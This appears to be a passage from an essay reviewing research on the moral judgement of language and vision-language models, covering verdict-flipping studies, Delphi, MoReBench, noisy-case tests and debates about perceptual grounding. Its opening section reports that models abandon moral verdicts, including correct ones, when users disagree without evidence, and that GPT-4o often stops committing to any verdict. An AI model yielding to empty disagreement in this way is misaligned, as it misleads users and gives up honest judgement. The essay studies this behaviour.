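In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (February 2026) looked more closely at models giving in to disagreement. They showed 13 models an uncaptioned picture and asked whether the behaviour in it was morally wrong. They then showed the picture again, disagreed with the answer without offering new evidence, and asked for a second verdict. They used 1,264 photographs from the same collection as Liu and colleagues, and 600 computer-generated pictures from another.

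The eight open models changed their verdicts on the photographs 33.5% of the time on average, and the five commercial ones 7.3%. The figures for the generated pictures were 42.9% and 16.4%. GPT-4o looked especially steady, with 2.5% on the photographs. However, the researchers left out any case in which a model declined to give a clear verdict. GPT-4o was undecided about 22% of the photographs at first and 45% after the disagreement, so the 2.5% leaves out the many cases in which it stopped committing to a verdict.

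After someone disagreed with their verdicts, most of the open models switched more often from approving to condemning than the other way. For two small Qwen models, this shift is little evidence about their moral judgment, because they then answered "morally wrong" to nearly everything. InternVL3.5-38B abandoned 61% of its correct verdicts on the photographs and 72% of its incorrect ones, which looks more like reversing its answer whenever someone objects than being persuaded.

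That model's results also show how much these rates depend on the set-up. Rabby and colleagues found that it changed 66% of its verdicts on the photographs after one objection. Liu and colleagues, who used the same collection and objected up to five times, found that it changed 15% to 19%. Liu's group also gave the model a text with each picture and worded its objections differently. A single percentage should therefore not be read as a fixed trait of the model.

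The picture does not change between the two questions, so the study isolates failures to keep a judgement, but it reveals less about whether the first judgement was sound. On the generated pictures, most models were right less than half the time. Guessing would have got about half right, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable cases. One possible reason for the low scores is that some of these pictures originally came with text and do not themselves show what makes the behaviour wrong.

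The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to reason step by step from the visible evidence and to ignore disagreement that the evidence did not support. This reduced the rate for the smallest Qwen3 model on the photographs from 27% to 0.7%, but more than doubled the rate for a larger one on the generated pictures. In the second, they deleted the conversation whenever a user disagreed, had the model judge the picture afresh five times and took a vote. This reduced the rate in every case they report.

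Deleting the conversation has a drawback that the test cannot reveal, because the users in the test never know anything useful. A real user might object that the man in the photograph is the child's father, or that the knife is a stage prop. Briggs's robot had the same problem once it stopped accepting its operator's claims. To tell a useful objection from an empty one, a model has to judge whether the user has given a reason, and looking at the picture five more times won't help it do that.

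### Older and newer models

None of these results come from the best models now available. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and several studies used much older ones. Some of the most striking results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were released in 2024. The study of flipped verdicts covered only open models with at most 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

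Results are mixed on whether newer models do better. On EgoNormia, GPT-4.1 scored 49.8%, ten points more than GPT-4o. On MM-SCALE, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 ordered pairs of actions no better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model from early 2025, although the margins of error for the commercial models were wide. These results don't justify assuming either that a later model has the same faults or that general progress has removed them.

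Anyone can run the published tests on a newer model, but a higher score may not mean that the model has become better at using the pictures. Its training data may have included the questions and answers, so it could have memorised the verdict on the bottle of water. A safer check would use new pictures and new actions, including some for which the text alone suggests the wrong answer.

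## Language models that learned morality from text

A model can also receive the facts of a case in writing, as in most research on the moral judgement of language models. This research bears directly on the acquisition claim, that a machine needs perception to acquire or understand moral concepts. A model trained only on text has never seen a wound or heard anyone cry. If it still judges moral cases well, a supporter of the claim has to say either that it lacks the concepts anyway or that the text passed on other people's perceptions.

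### Delphi

In October 2021 a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put a program called Delphi online and let anyone ask it moral questions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how the team took a language model trained on web text and trained it further on about 1.7 million moral judgements made by people. Delphi answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong. People who checked a sample of its answers agreed with about 92% of them.

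Users soon found serious failures. For example, Delphi labelled genocide acceptable "if it makes everybody happy", presumably because the training examples that mentioned happiness were usually labelled acceptable.

Even perfect agreement with people would have left doubt about whether Delphi was good at moral judgment. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare Delphi with a program that predicts how people answer mathematical questions. That program would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Delphi predicted moral opinion in much the same way, which Bennett and Maruyama's agent was also meant to do. But Delphi learned to do this from text alone, including how one added phrase can reverse a verdict.

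### Twelve published cases and twelve noisy ones

Kilov and colleagues wanted to test moral reasoning as well as verdicts. For their first experiment they took twelve cases from earlier research. In one, a popular technology reviewer finds a product "subpar and potentially harmful to users" and must choose between criticising it publicly and protecting her relationship with the company.

Six language models and 22 members of the public answered questions about the cases. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among those features by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action, and said what further information would help. The researchers kept only the best human answer to each case. They asked 590 other people to compare answers in pairs, without telling them which came from a model. GPT-4o's answers beat the human ones on four of the five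 questions, and no model did significantly worse than the humans on any question.

The researchers suspected that the cases had made the task too easy. Writers of moral dilemmas usually leave out irrelevant detail, use verbs such as "steal" or "lie" that already imply a judgement, and end with a choice between two options. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared twelve new cases with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail.

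In one case, a man called Ethan inspects a home for a cat rescue. The case mentions the warm weather, a passing train and Ethan's height. It also mentions three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him, and a boss who tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The only question is what Ethan should do next, so the reader has to realise that the children may be neglected.

The table shows how often people would prefer a model's list of features to the human list, converted from the researchers' reported log-odds.

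| Model | Published cases | Noisy cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Three of the six models therefore did modestly worse than people at finding what mattered in the noisy cases. The change is hard to attribute to noise alone, because the new cases could not have been in the models' training data and most of the new judges were British, whereas most of the first group lived in North America. Professional philosophers did not beat the other humans on any question. Either philosophical training doesn't help with cases like Ethan's, or the people comparing the answers could not recognise a better one.

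### Marking schemes by philosophers

*MoReBench* (2025) replaced these comparisons with detailed marking schemes. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require an answer to list everyone affected, and each has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A language model checks each answer against the criteria. An answer that meets criteria worth 3 and 2, misses another worth 2, and avoids a mistake weighted −3 gets 8 of 10 possible points, or 80%.

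The researchers applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models produce before they answer. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives the latter as 41.5%, but its results for individual models average 47.9%.) Bigger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same company. The researchers suggest that smaller models write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. If so, the score partly measures how much reasoning a model writes out.

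A good human answer might not score much higher than 48%. When the researchers asked experts to write high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas, two groups of these answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The comparison is rough because the experts wrote only about 500 words each.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models did different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might contain, while the models wrote an answer, and nobody puts every relevant point into an answer. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' schemes the models' schemes covered.

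| Model | Coverage by its marking scheme | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. Some combined two requirements, for example that a solution be both suitable and humane. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

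The reanalysis shows that the original scores understated what the models could do, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and after the rewriting the even smaller Gemma 3 4B scored about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have absorbed most of the relevant moral considerations. But the new criteria may be so general that almost any sensible essay meets them. Zhu and Lazar call their conclusion "a bounded claim" about structured dilemmas, and say a model could still fail where it has to discern for itself what matters.

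### Distractors and newer models

In July 2026, members of the group behind the cat-rescue case studied the same problem with newer models and a different method. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated the question after adding irrelevant details to the case, or after putting either an emotional but unrelated story or someone else's old chatbot conversation before it. If a model can tell what matters morally, its list should stay much the same.

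To compare two lists, the researchers used a program that converts each one into a vector, a long series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Each of the eight models had an average score between 0.80 and 0.86 for lists from clean and noisy versions of the same case, and between 0.57 and 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features a model listed but had much less effect on what they were. The researchers also included a very small model to check that the method could detect failure, and it scored close to the level for unrelated cases.

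Lazar concludes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the models "see right through the noise". The 2025 study measured something quite different, so its result does not necessarily contradict Lazar's, although it seems to.

| | 2025, noisy cases | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Features allowed | Up to five | Any number, combined from three attempts |
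| Compared with | A person's list | The model's own list for the clean case |
| Compared by | People | A fixed formula |

Newer models are probably part of the explanation. The limit of five features may also matter, because a model that lists the passing train has to leave something else out, while in a list of any length the train is a harmless extra. Comparing a model with itself also cannot reveal a mistake that it makes both times. The researchers acknowledge that a model that answered "harm, consent and fairness" to every question would get a perfect score for stability without any moral sensitivity.

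A stable list of features does not guarantee a stable verdict either. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Andrew Shaw and colleagues, also from 2026, in which irrelevant emotional stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The July study used the same stories but tested only which features models listed. The two results could both be right, because a model could list the same features after an emotional story but weigh them differently.

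### What the writer has already noticed

Supporters of perceptual grounding can reasonably reply to all these studies that whoever wrote the cases had already done the perceiving. Readers of Ethan's case learn from the text that the children are thin. A robot inspecting the same home would have to notice this for itself, among thousands of details that no writer would mention, such as the curtains and furniture. Likewise, only one of Blum's two subway passengers noticed that the woman beside them was uncomfortable, but both would have known if they had read a description that mentioned it.

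Lazar himself objects that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has "done almost all the work of moral sensitivity already". The dilemmas in *MoReBench* run from 44 to 393 words. Adding irrelevant details to a case helps only a little, because someone has still chosen to include the relevant ones, such as the presence of children.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that tested the moral judgement of language models. Only five used anything except text, and all but one of the 69 supplied cases in which the morally relevant features already stood out. In the exception, models played text adventure games and had to pick out what mattered from a stream of descriptions, though a game designer had written those descriptions.

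This reply supports the application claim, that a machine needs perception to apply moral concepts to the cases it meets. Video tests also support that claim, since models often miss or misjudge what matters in a filmed scene. But the reply supports the acquisition claim much less strongly. Suppose a model reads about Ethan, suggests that the children may be neglected, and recommends telling a child-protection service even though his boss wants silence. It has used the concept of neglect correctly, even if someone else noticed that the children were thin. The law student who learned what perjury is from a definition also has to hear or read a witness's words, and no one concludes from this that she doesn't understand perjury.

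### Performance and competence

A stronger defence of the acquisition claim is that the model does not understand neglect either and only produces the kind of answer that usually follows such a story. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral competence from moral performance, which requires only that a model's outputs be morally appropriate, whatever produced them.

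Haas and colleagues discuss three difficulties in testing models for moral competence. The first is what they call the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments. The second is that a moral decision depends on many interacting considerations, including some that are not moral. The third is that people in different societies reasonably disagree about morality, while the same models serve all of them. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to expose a model's failures, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence.

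An adversarial test might use a case that resembles a familiar wrong, such as burglary, but lacks what makes burglary wrong. For example, a man climbs through his neighbour's window at night and leaves with her jewellery. She is in hospital and has asked him to take it to her daughter because the lock on her door is broken. A model that only matched the story to others about burglars would condemn him. A correct answer would be better evidence against such matching if the model also condemned a man who had invented the request.

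The distinction matters most when a model will be used on cases unlike any in its tests. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Haas's co-author Joshua May works, gives the example of deciding who receives an organ transplant. A hospital cannot test a model on every combination of patients, so it needs some reason to expect good answers in the cases it hasn't tested.

Earlier models gave reason for doubt. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from Lazar's research group, describes a study in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two psychological questionnaires, one about general moral values and the other about particular cases. People's answers to the first partly predict their answers to the second, but this connection was very weak in the models. A model could apparently endorse loyalty in general but give it no special weight in a story about a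 disloyal friend.

Lazar's group has since tested newer models for coherence. The researchers wrote 100 sets of seven statements describing outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable, and had models choose repeatedly between these and other outcomes. For example, a set might run from saving ten people from a fire to saving a million. A model that sometimes chooses to preserve a famous painting instead of saving people should do so less often as the number of people rises. The best models followed the expected order between 70% and 80% of the time. A model trained only to predict text did so 10% of the time.

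Those scores are too low for a model with settled values, but there is no obvious sign that a lack of perception caused them. The models could rank the seven statements in a set almost perfectly, so they evidently grasped that saving more people is better. Lazar observes that their choices were more coherent on subjects close to their later training, in which companies shape how a model behaves. He suggests, but has not yet tested, that this training gives a model a consistent character only on familiar subjects. If he is right, more varied training of this kind would help, but giving the models cameras would not.

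Some writers would deny that language models are morally competent, whatever the tests found. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Véliz and Semler disagree over the same issue, which is more about feeling and caring than about the ability to sense. A text-trained machine that lacked concern for others would not gain it by learning to recognise faces.

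### Models trained on text and models tested on text

Many of the models in these studies, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, and recent versions of Claude and Gemini, trained on images as well as text. The researchers gave them written cases, so the results show that a model can judge a case without seeing it, but not that it could have learned its moral concepts from text alone.

The studies also included models trained only on text, though none was designed to compare them with models trained on images. In *MoReBench*, six text-only models from the GPT-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families satisfied an average of 59% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, compared with 48% for the eight models trained on images. The companies behind the second group tend to publish only summaries of their models' reasoning, which meet fewer criteria than the full reasoning does, so training on images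 probably did not cause the lower score.

Kilov and colleagues' noisy cases from 2025 allow the same comparison. Llama 3.3, which learned only from text, did about as well as the human respondents at finding the relevant features. The two models that did worst, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were both trained on images. In Zhu and Lazar's study, the small models that covered more than 80% of the philosophers' criteria were also text-only. Comparing six or eight models that differ in size, age and design cannot isolate the effect of images. But the text-only models were not clearly worse, as they should have been if moral concepts depended on perception.

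A defender of the acquisition claim can still say that these models learned from people who could see. Someone who wrote that a child flinched had watched a child flinch. The text therefore contains the results of an enormous amount of perception, and a model trained on it may depend on that perception. This is very likely true, but it weakens the claim considerably, because a machine would then need only access to a record left by creatures that perceive and would not need senses of its own.

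### Sensory and non-sensory features of words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues measured what text leaves out. They had several language models rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated. Some ratings covered features such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word's meaning is. Others covered how strongly people experience the thing by sight, touch or smell, or which part of the body they use to act on it.

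The models' ratings were closest to people's for non-sensory features, less close for sensory ones, and least close for those involving bodily movement. Models trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision. This is some of the best evidence that experience of the world adds something to a model's concepts that text does not fully supply.

The result is more encouraging for moral concepts than it sounds. Much of the difference between "cruel" and "kind" is evaluative, and the pleasantness of a word's meaning was among the features that the models recovered best. A word like "unjust" has little sensory content, but "scald" is different, because how badly hot tea hurts a bare arm is partly a sensory matter. A model could presumably know that scalding someone is wrong and still misjudge how much worse it is than spilling cold water on him. However, rating single words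 is very different from judging a case, so the study can only suggest where text-trained models are likely to be weak.

### Whether words can ground other words

Harnad's account, on which people can learn most words from other words, predicts some of this. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated a dictionary as a network in which arrows run from the words in a definition to the word they define. They calculated that the smallest set of words from which a reader could work out all the others was about 1% of the dictionary.

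In a dictionary of 50,000 words, a reader would therefore need to learn only about 500 through the senses. A huge number of different sets would work, so no particular list of words has to come from experience. "Unjust" could be one of the 49,500 words that the reader learns from definitions. This counts against the view that each moral concept needs its own perceptual base.

Harnad has argued that ChatGPT's words connect to the world only through the people who read and write them, and that its remarkable abilities must come from regularities in language on a vast scale. His theory allows a learner to get moral concepts from text only after connecting some words to the world by other means, which a text-only model has not done.

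In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being with no senses that could still think about mathematics, for instance, or its own existence. If so, a language model's lack of senses does not prove that it cannot think or understand. Chalmers does not claim this shows that language models think, since they might fail to for some other reason.

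A pure thinker would probably find some moral concepts easier than others. It could understand that splitting six things four, one and one among three people with equal claims is unfair, since this is largely arithmetic. It might grasp that a promise gives someone a claim on the person who made it. But if it had never felt or sensed anything, its concept of a wound could consist only of how wounds relate to other things, such as knives, doctors and the wish to avoid them. Semler thinks knowing those relations is enough to know one's obligations, but Véliz disagrees.

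In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give a more specific account of how a text-trained model's words might refer to things. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that only one matters to Harnad's question, which is whether the model's internal states are about things in the world. They draw on a theory from the philosophy of mind that says a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and that it gets this function from a history of selection. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping blood.

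Training can provide a history of this kind. When people reward a model for accurate answers, training preserves whatever internal states helped the model get the facts right. Mollo and Millière conclude that those states can be about the facts themselves, even though the model has only received text. They think a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

Their argument applies less well to "cruel" than to "Paris is in France". A rater can look up where Paris is, but usually judges cruelty by her own opinion. Rewarding a model for agreeing with her preserves states in the model that track what raters call cruel, which is the same as tracking cruelty only when the raters are right. The surgeons who once operated on newborns without anaesthetic would have rewarded a model for agreeing that the practice was not cruel, whether or not the model had a camera.

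### People born blind

People blind from birth learn a great deal about the visible world from what others tell them, though no human being has learned everything from text. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child called Kelli. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, because for her "look" meant exploring by touch. She also worked out that sighted people look with their eyes and cannot see something behind a barrier.

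*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, 2021) later found the same mixture of gaps and understanding. Blind people agreed less than sighted people about the colours of particular things, but they understood just as well why things have colours. They expected two examples of the same natural kind, such as a gemstone, to share a colour, and two cars to differ, even when the researchers invented objects on an imaginary island. The blind participants had learned how colour works without seeing it, and the gaps in their knowledge were mostly individual facts.

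Moral judgement depends heavily on working out what people believe and intend, and blindness seems to make little difference to that ability. In 2009 Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe scanned the brains of blind and sighted adults listening to stories about characters who learned something by seeing or hearing it. Adults blind from birth used the same brain regions as sighted adults to think about the characters' beliefs, including beliefs that came from sight. Richard Bernstein, who has been blind since birth, joined the Michigan Supreme Court in 2015. He decides appeals, including some about negligence, after his staff have read the documents to him.

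These findings rule out the idea that moral concepts depend specifically on vision, and so count against the view that a machine would learn morality mainly from labelled photographs. But a blind judge has heard people cry, burned his fingers and lost his temper, so he can connect the words in a case file with other experience, including the form of life that Graff thinks moral learners need. No group of people lacks every sense, as a text-only model does.
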